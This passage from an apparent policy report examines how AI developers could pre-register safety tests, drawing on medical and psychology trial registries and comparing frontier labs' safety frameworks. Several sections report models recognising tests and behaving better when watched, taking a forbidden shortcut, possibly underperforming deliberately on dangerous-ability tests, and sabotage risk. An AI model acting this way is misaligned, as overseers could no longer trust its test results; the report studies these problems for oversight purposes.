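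The audit uses only the size of each suite. Kaur assumed the failure rates, and not all the suites measure harmful answers. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The audit shows that these suites are too small to support claims about rare harms, but it doesn't assess the quality of their questions.

### Who has to prove what

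A perfect score can still be an unclear result. Suppose Alder will tolerate a failure rate of 0.1%, and its model passes all 520 prompts. The 95% upper limit is 0.57%, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly six times what Alder will tolerate. The test doesn't show whether the rate exceeds 0.1%, so Alder releases the model under the rule "release unless danger is shown" but holds it back under "release only if danger is ruled out".

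The choice of rule also affects how well developers test. "Release unless danger is shown" favours small tests, because they rarely show danger, and a developer that tested nothing would always be free to release. Under "Release only if danger is ruled out", an uncertain developer must test more or delay, as OpenAI did when it paused some work on Astra. But benchmarks alone cannot always satisfy this rule. For harms below Kaur's ceiling, even a perfectly safe model could never be released unless the criterion also accepted other kinds of evidence.

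The amount of evidence required should depend on the harm each possible error would do, whether releasing a dangerous model or needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Kaur's rule is to release when the probability of danger times the harm of a wrong release is no more than the probability of safety times the harm of a needless delay. If a wrong release is 100 times as harmful as a needless delay, the odds of danger must be no higher than 1 to 100, so someone who starts from even odds needs a clean result that reduces them at least a hundredfold. The table gives the number of clean trials required, again comparing a dangerous rate with half that rate.

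| Cost of a wrong release, relative to a needless delay | Dangerous rate 1% | Dangerous rate 0.1% | Dangerous rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The usual 95% standard allows the same one-in-twenty risk of a false pass whether the failure is an insulting answer or working instructions for a nerve agent.

The number of clean trials needed also depends on the starting odds. If Alder begins by thinking that the model is nine times as likely to be acceptable as dangerous, it needs 478 clean trials at the 1% rate instead of 915, so a developer can nearly halve its test by starting out optimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) defends using earlier knowledge in this way. It reanalyses the contrast agent with starting beliefs centred on the old agent's risk, which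 lowers the upper limit from 1.8% to 0.11%. It also shows that several supposedly neutral starting points give very different limits after a clean result, so a tester who wants a neutral starting point still has to choose among them.

The argument is persuasive for a contrast agent, because doctors had long experience with a similar product. It is weaker when the reason for testing an AI model is that it may have abilities its predecessor lacked. In both cases, the deposited plan should include the starting odds alongside the pass mark.

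Winkler and his co-authors also warn that a high estimate of an error rate is not always cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first child to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. They calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder when they used the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-alarm rate, and a 5.3% chance when they used their best estimate. A developer that assumed the highest plausible false-alarm rate for its misuse monitor would likewise underestimate the chance that an alarm indicated real misuse.

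The developer is badly placed to set the cost ratio alone, because it loses revenue from a delay, while most of the people harmed by a wrong release may have no connection with the company. Delay can also hurt outsiders, including security staff who would have used the model to find and repair flaws. This is a reason to publish the ratio, so that people who could be harmed by a release or by a delay can dispute it.

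### What breaks the calculation

All these figures assume that trials are independent and resemble real use. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, Alder's 520 prompts provide as much information as about 153 independent prompts, and the upper limit on Alder's failure rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

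Developers can also confuse counts of prompts with counts of answers. Kaur cites the 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 answers, but didn't report how many of them were harmful. A reader can estimate what share of prompts led to harmful behaviour, but not how often a user would get a harmful answer.

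Weak elicitation is a bigger problem, because the bound applies only to the method the tester used. If that method couldn't have drawn out the ability, a thousand failed attempts are no more reassuring than ten. Medical reviewers have the same problem with side effects. When a study reports no cases of a side effect, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

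If a model saw a test's questions in training, its score can overstate or understate the danger it poses. On a test of dangerous knowledge, memorised answers make the model look more capable than it is, as OpenAI worried had happened with Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. On a test of refusals, a model may have learned to reject familiar wording but still comply when someone puts the request in the past tense or another language. Kaur also found that prompts in two popular benchmarks resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled ordinary users' requests. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but nobody has published a large enough collection of real attacks to check.

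The last problem is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises a test and may behave differently because of it. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found two OpenAI models explicitly reasoning about being tested in a few per cent of samples. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that in late 2026 newer OpenAI models did so in more than half the runs of one safety test. OpenAI reports that more capable models are better at spotting artificial settings, though these two figures don't measure a trend because the tests and models differ.

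What a model is told about a safety test can raise or lower its score. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models in a safety test and in roughly similar real use, and all six did worse in the test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the scores in opposite directions.

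Anthropic's Fable 5.2 seems to have changed in the more worrying direction, behaving better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark. The previous model's rate barely differed between the two prompts. The result comes from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. On tests of dangerous ability, the corresponding fear is that a model will deliberately underperform. Anthropic raises this possibility in its risk report, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

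More trials don't solve this problem, because ten thousand prompts that the model recognises as a test would only give a very precise estimate of how it behaves in tests. Reporting how often a model notices isn't enough either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this complaint about the system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reports that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, but gives little or no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

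A criterion can require the developer to measure how much a model's behavior changes when it can tell it is being tested. The developer would run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test, compare the results with internal use where it can, and state beforehand how large a gap it will accept. A larger gap would make the result unclear, whatever the score. This check would miss a model that recognizes both versions as tests, because its results would show no gap. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A developer that fixes its test environment a year ahead may therefore have to replace it before the test begins, and would need to deposit the new version before anyone sees a result.

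## What registration achieved in medicine and psychology

American medical researchers began filing study plans in a national registry in 2000, and psychologists adopted the practice in the 2010s. Researchers have since compared registered studies with unregistered ones and checked published papers against their registered plans. Registration seems to have reduced the number of favorable results, but mainly where the plan was detailed or someone enforced it.

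### Why medicine built registries

A trial registry is a public database where researchers enter a trial's purpose, its design and the outcomes they intend to measure. It guards against companies hiding an entire trial, or publishing the trial but switching the outcome. For example, a company might plan to compare death rates, find no difference, and report a drop in chest pain instead.

In 2004, GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million to settle a lawsuit over suppressed trial results, which showed that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children (Sim and Detmer, 2005, *Beyond Trial Registration*). Cases like this made trial registries a public issue. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, already existed, but many researchers didn't use it.

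In 2005, the journals in the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which include the leading general medical journals, began refusing to publish new trials unless researchers had registered them by the time the first patient enrolled. A 2007 US law then required researchers to register many trials of drugs and devices, and to post the results in the registry within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, whether or not a journal published them. Regulators had no workable way to fine anyone who ignored the law until they issued a further rule in 2016, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*.

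### Fewer positive results

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined large heart disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

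The later trials' other results suggest how registration could have caused the drop. Twelve of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, almost half of the later trials could have claimed success, not far below the earlier rate of 57%.

But registration arrived at the same time as other changes, so these 55 trials can't isolate its effect. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas individual researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say their study's design doesn't allow causal conclusions.

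Their list of trials raises two further doubts. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened (Kirillova, 2012, *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*). They may therefore have been registered well after they were planned, and in some cases after patients had enrolled. The earlier and later trials also measured different things. By a rough count, ten of the 17 early successes were on intermediate measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which are usually easier to change than the number of deaths or heart attacks. Only four of the later trials had an intermediate measure as their main outcome. If all the trials that used intermediate measures are excluded, the success rate still falls from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21, so the difference in measures doesn't explain the drop.

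In psychology, the best-known comparison involves Registered Reports, a format in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal agrees to publish the paper before the researchers collect any data. The journal *Cortex* introduced it in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. Authors can add exploratory analyses later, but they can make only minor changes to the plan, and only with the editor's approval.

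*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Parapsychology had a forerunner of the format long before mainstream psychology did. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, cite research that also found fewer significant results in those early reports than in traditional articles.

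This comparison doesn't prove causation either, because researchers chose whether to use the format. A team that expects a null result gains the most from guaranteed publication, so Registered Reports may attract doubtful hypotheses. Besides fixing the plan, the format lets reviewers improve a weak design before the study is run, and journals publish negative results that would otherwise have gone unpublished. Scheel and colleagues call a reduction in bias "a plausible factor" in the gap. If most of the gap comes from the guarantee of publication, an AI developer that only fixes its criteria in advance should expect a much smaller effect.

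Studies find that ordinary pre-registration, without the review or the guarantee, has smaller effects. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not pre-registered. It found no robust evidence that pre-registration prevented researchers from selecting favourable analyses or inventing hypotheses after seeing the data. The pre-registered studies tended to have larger samples and more often included a calculation of the sample size needed, which may be an important benefit for safety tests.

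The newest figures come from *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026), which examined 2,006 sports science papers published in 2024. Among papers with a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45% of those that were pre-registered and 57% of those that were not. Bennett and colleagues call the effect negligible. But there was little reason to expect a larger one, because in 93 of the 134 pre-registered papers with a hypothesis, the registration contained a different hypothesis or none.

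Experiments could settle the question of cause, but researchers have run very few. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, a 2025 review of attempts to make research more reliable, found 105 studies of such attempts, five of them randomised experiments.

### Plans that nobody compared with the results

A public plan is useful only if someone compares it with the final paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this for every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015. They listed the outcomes researchers had specified before each trial began and looked for each one in the published paper. They accepted any change the paper disclosed.

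Of the 67 trials, 58 had undisclosed discrepancies. This figure overstates the problem, because a single missing secondary outcome was enough for a trial to be counted. The papers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes. Still, 13 trials left out at least one main outcome, and the papers added 365 outcomes without saying they were new.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. *The Lancet* printed most of those it received, after an average delay of 150 days, while the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one.

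Editors at the *New England Journal* argued that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, but this took the researchers between one and seven hours per trial. They and the editors of *JAMA* also said they lacked space for all the planned outcomes, although the average paper added about three undeclared outcomes in the *New England Journal* and four in *JAMA*. In defending one paper, the *New England Journal*'s editors confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that plans can turn out to be wrong and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Plans can be wrong, but the reporting standard allows researchers to change an outcome as long as they say so.

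Enforcement of the duty to post results has also been patchy. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance and posted summary results in a registry for 46%. Including journal articles and conference abstracts, 81% had reported results within five years. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that about nine in ten of the universities' trials due to report had no summary results on that registry in October 2020. The study counted only four trials without results that US law required to report, but the true number is probably higher because a US court had extended the law to older trials in February 2020.

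In psychology, the journal *Psychological Science* gave a badge from 2015 to papers whose authors declared that they had pre-registered their study. Nobody reviewed the plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, collected all 38 plans behind the papers that had received the badge by November 2017. They had to drop 11 plans before comparing the rest with the published papers, seven because they lacked basic details and four because it wasn't clear which document was the final plan.

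Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation they did not fully disclose. Many of these deviations involved choices that make it easy to get a favourable result. In 13 studies the authors had changed the statistical analysis without fully disclosing it, and in 12 they had changed the rules for excluding data. Claesen and colleagues did not test whether these changes affected the conclusions, and some were probably harmless. A later study of 300 psychology papers, *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024), also found that plans often lacked detail and that undisclosed deviations were common.

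### A registry entry is not a plan

Economists can study the effect of registration separately from the effect of how much detail is registered, because the American Economic Association's registry lets researchers register a trial without uploading an analysis plan. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) covers 15,992 test results from 314 articles about randomised trials in 15 leading journals. Researchers had registered 83 of these trials before they ended, 44 with an analysis plan and 39 without.

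If researchers adjust their analyses until they get a significant result, too many results should fall just past the threshold for significance. Brodeur and colleagues looked for this pattern and found no difference between registered and unregistered trials. They also estimated that significant results were 1.65 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones for registered trials, and 1.67 times as likely for unregistered trials.

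Among registered trials, having a plan seemed to matter. The ratio was 1.38 for trials with a plan and 2.09 for those without. Near the usual 5% threshold, the share of results that were just significant was about 10 percentage points lower for trials with a plan. There was no difference at the looser 10% threshold.

This is the best evidence that detail matters, but researchers chose whether to write a plan, and Brodeur and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance. Trials with a plan also didn't differ significantly from unregistered trials at the threshold, so the trials registered without a plan may have been an unusually bad group. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might disappear if journals made plans compulsory. Reluctant researchers could comply by writing vague ones. Some registrations in the sample already listed an outcome as broad as "health outcomes" rather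 than something precise, such as the number of cardiac arrests.

Even experts in pre-registration can wrongly claim to have pre-registered an analysis. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that new findings in social and behavioural science replicate well when researchers use rigorous methods, including pre-registration. The team included the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes the practice. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. According to the retraction notice, the team had not pre-registered the analyses behind the headline claim, despite stating in the paper that they had, and had selected outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data.

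Two outside critics prompted the investigation, which took more than seven months. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica (2024), one of the reviewers involved, reports searching for the registered plans that the paper under investigation said existed for its pilot studies and finding only a few. Reviewers had complained about missing information on the pilots before publication. The project's files were online, but the false claim stayed in print until someone compared them with the paper.

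### What separated success from failure

Four conditions recur in these cases. The plan has to be detailed enough to rule something out. It has to be in a registry that its authors don't control, so that everyone can identify the final version. Someone has to compare the plan with the report, and a mismatch has to have consequences.

The evidence for the first condition comes mainly from economics. The evidence for the other three comes mostly from failures where they were missing. Claesen and colleagues couldn't evaluate plans that existed in several partly updated versions. The medical journals had detailed plans available for many trials, but their editors often didn't check them or act on other people's checks. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, had already called for audits and individual accountability, so that somebody would face consequences when results went missing.

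Registered Reports combine all four conditions. The editor reviews the plan, keeps a copy, compares it with the finished paper and can refuse to publish if the authors departed from it. This may be why Registered Reports show the largest difference in results, although we can't tell from that difference how much each condition contributed.

Alder, the imaginary AI developer, could meet the first two conditions by itself by writing a precise criterion and depositing it with an outside body. It couldn't meet the other two alone, because a company that checks its own compliance and decides its own penalty can excuse any deviation. If checking took a few hours per medical trial, an outside reviewer could spend a week on each of Alder's major releases for very little money compared with the cost of training the model.

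### Where AI testing is different

Medical researchers usually hope to find an effect, so registration should reduce the number of positive results. A developer testing an AI model for dangerous abilities hopes to find none, so registration, if it works, should reduce the number of null results. A registry full of null results would therefore not show that registration was working for AI safety tests.

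AI developers also know much more about their product before the formal test than drug researchers do. In a blinded trial, the researchers don't know which patients are receiving the drug, and they may have only limited evidence that it works. An AI company tests snapshots of a model throughout training. If Alder's snapshot solves 17 hacking tasks in May, a pass mark of 20 deposited in June isn't much of a constraint, even though the final test comes in July.

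Brodeur and colleagues posted their plan after collecting the test results from published papers but, by their account, before analysing them. They couldn't prove the order, so they asked readers to treat their study as exploratory. A developer can avoid this problem by depositing its criterion before training begins, or by keeping the one it used for the previous model. If it has to write a new criterion later, the deposit should list every relevant score its staff have already seen. The pass mark should also be based on an estimate of how much harm is tolerable, because a mark based on the expected score would rise with each more capable model.

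Unlike a drug, a model can also change between its test and its release. A drug company can't change the molecule during a trial and sell the new version based on the old results, but an AI developer can retrain a model, replace its safety filters or give it new tools in a few days. The criterion therefore has to specify the exact version tested, including its safeguards, and which changes require a new test. Otherwise a developer could follow its plan and still release a version it never tested.

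Repeating an AI test also takes far less time and money than repeating a medical trial. Large heart trials often take most of a decade, so researchers can't run five and report the best. Alder could run its 100 hacking tasks five times in a day and report only the best score. In medicine, a registry can expose a hidden trial because the trial has its own entry. An AI registry would need an entry for every run, preferably from a log kept by an outside body, since a developer can leave an embarrassing run out of its own log. Because AI tests are easy to repeat, an outside tester with access to the same model could also rerun Alder's evaluation to check the reported score, which is rarely practical with a trial of thousands of patients.

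### Sealed deposits

Publishing a trial's plan doesn't change how a drug acts on patients, but publishing an AI test can ruin it, because later models may train on the questions. A detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon might also be dangerous to publish.

A sealed deposit lets a developer commit to a test without revealing it. The simplest method is to give the full document to a neutral body that records the date and keeps the document confidential. The economists' registry similarly lets researchers hide the details of a registration until a chosen date. Brodeur and colleagues could read every registration in their sample, presumably because the papers' authors had lifted any embargo after publication. But the sample contained only published papers, so it can't show how often researchers leave a registration sealed when they abandon a study.

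The other method uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash or create a different file with the same one. Alder would put its questions, scoring method and pass mark in one file, add a long random number, and publish only the file's hash. After the test, it would release the file, and anyone could recalculate the hash to confirm that the file was unchanged. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the contents of a short file by, for example, trying every pass mark from 0 to 100 until the hash matches.

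A matching hash proves that the file existed when the hash was published, but not that it was the only file. Alder could publish hashes of twenty files, each with a different pass mark, and later open the most convenient one. A registry can prevent this by accepting only one numbered deposit per test and model, and by requiring the developer to open every deposit by a fixed date, even if it cancels the test or the release. If the questions are too dangerous to publish, an auditor with the right clearance can open the file instead.

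Usually only the test questions need to be secret. Alder could publish the property it is measuring, the pass mark and the decision rule, and seal the rest. Critics could then argue about the pass mark before the test is run.

Sealing the test doesn't protect it from whoever wrote it. If Alder writes the questions, it can train its model on them and still produce a valid hash. An outside body would have to write the questions and keep them from Alder until the test. Even then, if the tester sends the questions to a model on Alder's servers, Alder can record them. The tester would have to run the model on its own computers or write new questions for the next test.

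## Developers' thresholds and how they have been revised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish safety frameworks that specify in advance the dangers, some of the consequences and, in two cases, who decides. None of the frameworks requires the company to deposit its tests with an outside body before running them. How far a framework binds a company depends on what the text leaves open and how easily the company can change it.

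### One danger in three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, published in April. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026 but does not appear to have published it. OpenAI's 1 September announcement that Astra had reached the framework's Critical level still linked to the April 2025 version.

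The table compares their thresholds for helping people with limited skills or resources to make chemical or biological weapons.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | The model gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known threats (the High level) | The model helps actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm "at severe scale" |
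| Baseline | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Test | None named | Automated tests, with deeper studies if needed | "Early warning evaluations" |
| Pass mark | None; developers should make a "strong argument" for safety | Score levels set in advance, with no figures in the framework | Adjustable "alert thresholds", with no figures in the framework |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |
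| What follows | Anthropic maintains or improves its existing protections | Security controls during development, and safeguards against misuse before release | Safeguards and a safety case before release |

All three descriptions depend on an unspecified amount of help. Anthropic's includes "significantly", the word that made the novice threshold discussed earlier ambiguous, and OpenAI's "meaningful" is no more precise. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had sharpened its definitions, but its current framework still puts no figure on "severe". Under any of these thresholds, two evaluators could read the results of the novice laboratory trial and reach opposite conclusions.

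A fixed baseline is useful because, if a developer compared each model only with its predecessor, every increase in danger could look small while the total became large. OpenAI avoids this by measuring from 2021. Anthropic similarly suggests the best AI models of 2023 as a baseline for its separate threshold on novel weapons.

OpenAI comes closest of the companies to fixing a pass mark, with preset scores that it calls indicative thresholds. If a model scores below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it hasn't reached the High level and recommend no further action. If it scores above them, the group can conclude that it has reached High or ask for deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. This works as a screen if the automated tests are sensitive. But if weak elicitation produces a low score, the group may never order the study that would have revealed the model's ability.

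Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds slightly below the dangerous level to give early warning. When a model crosses one, the company investigates, and it may raise the threshold if it concludes that the model is still far from the dangerous level and the risk is acceptable. This could be a sensible correction if the threshold was set too low. But it also allows the company to raise a threshold because a model has crossed it, and the framework doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve the change.

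Anthropic declines to specify tests in its policy, writing that it cannot currently give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It also acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as good risk assessment.

OpenAI's rule for the Critical level sets the firmest consequence in any of the three frameworks. The company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Because OpenAI writes that standard itself, it also controls when the halt ends.

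### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published all 780 scores, each with the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Their ideal framework starts with a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm that a developer will accept. The developer then makes the usual conditional promise, but states both the danger and the required protection as measurable levels.

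Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a developer would score 54% if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
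| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most developers scored close to zero on looking for dangers outside their predefined categories. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. They mostly addressed loss of control over a model by describing research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would apply. Governance was weak in practice, although strong examples existed. The median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

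The percentages measure what developers have written down, which may differ from what they do, and a framework can earn credit for a commitment regardless of its quality. The scores also depend on judgements about wording and on the weight given to each criterion. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers, and based the criteria on an earlier proposal by one of them. A critic who thinks nuclear power is a poor model for AI could reasonably ignore the gap between 34% and 100%.

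The gap between 18% and 54% is harder to dismiss, because it comes from comparing developers with one another. If one company can commit to something in writing, a rival needs a reason why it can't. Stelling and colleagues accept that some vagueness may be pragmatic while the science is immature, but they conclude that outsiders often can't predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its commitments.

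### When a criterion stops telling models apart

A precise criterion can also stop working if its test saturates, meaning that every new model scores close to the maximum, as Astra did on ExploitBench. A saturated test can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, so the developer has to find a harder test, treat the threshold as crossed or rely on judgement.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, specified evaluations in advance, set an amount of computing power for elicitation, and included a safety margin meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the specified evaluations with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It argued that predefined tests could miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance.

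This made the policy stricter, because Anthropic now had to rule out danger, but also looser, because it could choose the evidence for doing so after seeing how the model performed.

The older rules made mistakes easier to catch. When it published the 2024 revision, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and had replaced some of the specified tasks. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation methods, such as giving a model several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed both more flexibility and better tracking. Its staff could detect the delay because the policy stated a deadline, but they would have had much more trouble detecting a breach of a duty to make a strong argument.

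By February 2026, Anthropic was having trouble applying its threshold for AI research, which was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted, as it had in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, that confidently ruling out such a capability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, even though the policy required a similar analysis only for models that had crossed the threshold.

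That was a sensible precaution, but it didn't settle whether the threshold could be ruled out. Under the policy then in force, the test was whether a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, which is a stronger claim than saying it hasn't crossed one. If reasonable experts disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, it probably isn't far away.

Such a judgement can draw on the opinions of staff who use the model every day. Suppose Alder asks 20 of its engineers whether its model could replace a junior researcher, and all 20 say no. If they were a random sample, the rule-out formula would put the share of engineers who would say yes below about 14%. It wouldn't limit the chance that all of them were wrong. They may have used the model only as an assistant and never tried giving it a junior researcher's job. They may also own shares in Alder, which could bias their answers.

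A survey can still be part of a criterion if the developer decides in advance whom it will ask, the exact question and how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold. Staff also need to answer anonymously and have enough time to try the work. Without these rules, Alder could keep interviewing anyone who said yes until they changed their mind, and accept every no without question.

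Google DeepMind may also judge a model's ability to automate AI research partly from how much the company's own research has sped up. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into automating AI research than it does. That is plausible, but a company can only measure a speedup after it has begun.

Even a numerical threshold can be ambiguous. A model crosses Anthropic's current threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly the cause. If progress normally multiplies the effective scale of AI systems by 9 each year, doubling the rate would multiply it by about 81, because two years' progress would fit into one. Anthropic revised the wording in April 2026 after readers pointed out that it could also refer to doubling researchers'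 productivity. It revised the threshold again in July to exclude cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress unchanged. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

When tests are inconclusive, a developer can apply stronger safeguards because it can't rule out that a model is dangerous, as OpenAI did when it paused some work on Astra. Google DeepMind uses the same approach in one of its lower thresholds, which a model reaches if the company can't rule out that, without safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control.

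A developer can usually take this approach only once per threshold. If Alder can't rule out an ability in one model, it probably won't be able to rule it out in the next, more capable one. Alder then can't use the threshold to distinguish the two models, so it needs a higher threshold with a new test. Because switching on existing safeguards is a much smaller burden than stopping development, a developer may also accept "we can't rule it out" as a reason to switch them on but demand much stronger evidence before stopping.

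### A test for legitimate revision

Frameworks have to change. Tests saturate, companies discover new dangers and some rules turn out to be mistakes. An outsider still needs a way to distinguish a correction from a company excusing itself. The following test adapts what trial registries and the AI studies discussed earlier require of a changed plan:

1. The company makes the change before it knows the relevant result, which may be a test score or whether its safeguards meet the old standard.
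2. It explains the change and says what it has learned since it wrote the old rule.
3. It dates the change and keeps the old text available.
4. It applies the new rule to later models as well as the one awaiting release.
5. Someone who doesn't benefit from the release reviews the change.

The timing of a change matters most when the change makes release easier. A company that discovers a serious danger late should tighten its rules immediately. A revision can meet all five conditions and still be unwise, because they cover only whether the company changed its rule fairly.

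| Revision | Before the result | Explained | Dated | Applied to later models | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security standard, May 2025 | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | None disclosed |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None disclosed |
| Anthropic's pause commitment, February 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | None disclosed |
| OpenAI's rewrite, August 2026 | No | Partly | Announcement only | Unknown | None disclosed |

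Anthropic's current policy requires the company's board to approve revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. This is a check on the chief executive, but the board also has a duty to the company, so its approval isn't the independent review that the fifth condition requires.

#### Anthropic's security standard

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for preventing theft of its more dangerous models. The earlier version explicitly excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working under the influence of a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

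Anthropic gave a reason for each danger. For biological and chemical weapons, it worried that large numbers of people might get access to a model without safeguards. It thought a jailbreak that worked for everyone was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. For automated AI research, it worried mainly that a model might commit sabotage inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

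The second reason is fairly convincing. The first is weaker, because one insider could give many people access by stealing a model and publishing it. Neither reason depends on anything Anthropic identified as a new discovery. If the old standard covered a threat that didn't matter, Anthropic could have said so when it wrote the standard.

The timing is the main concern, because by then Anthropic would have known a good deal about both Opus 4 and its own security. Anthropic didn't say in its changelog whether it would have met the old standard. If it would have, the revision made little difference to the release; otherwise, Anthropic lowered a requirement that it was about to fail. One sentence on this in the changelog would have let outsiders tell which was the case.

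#### OpenAI's clause on rivals

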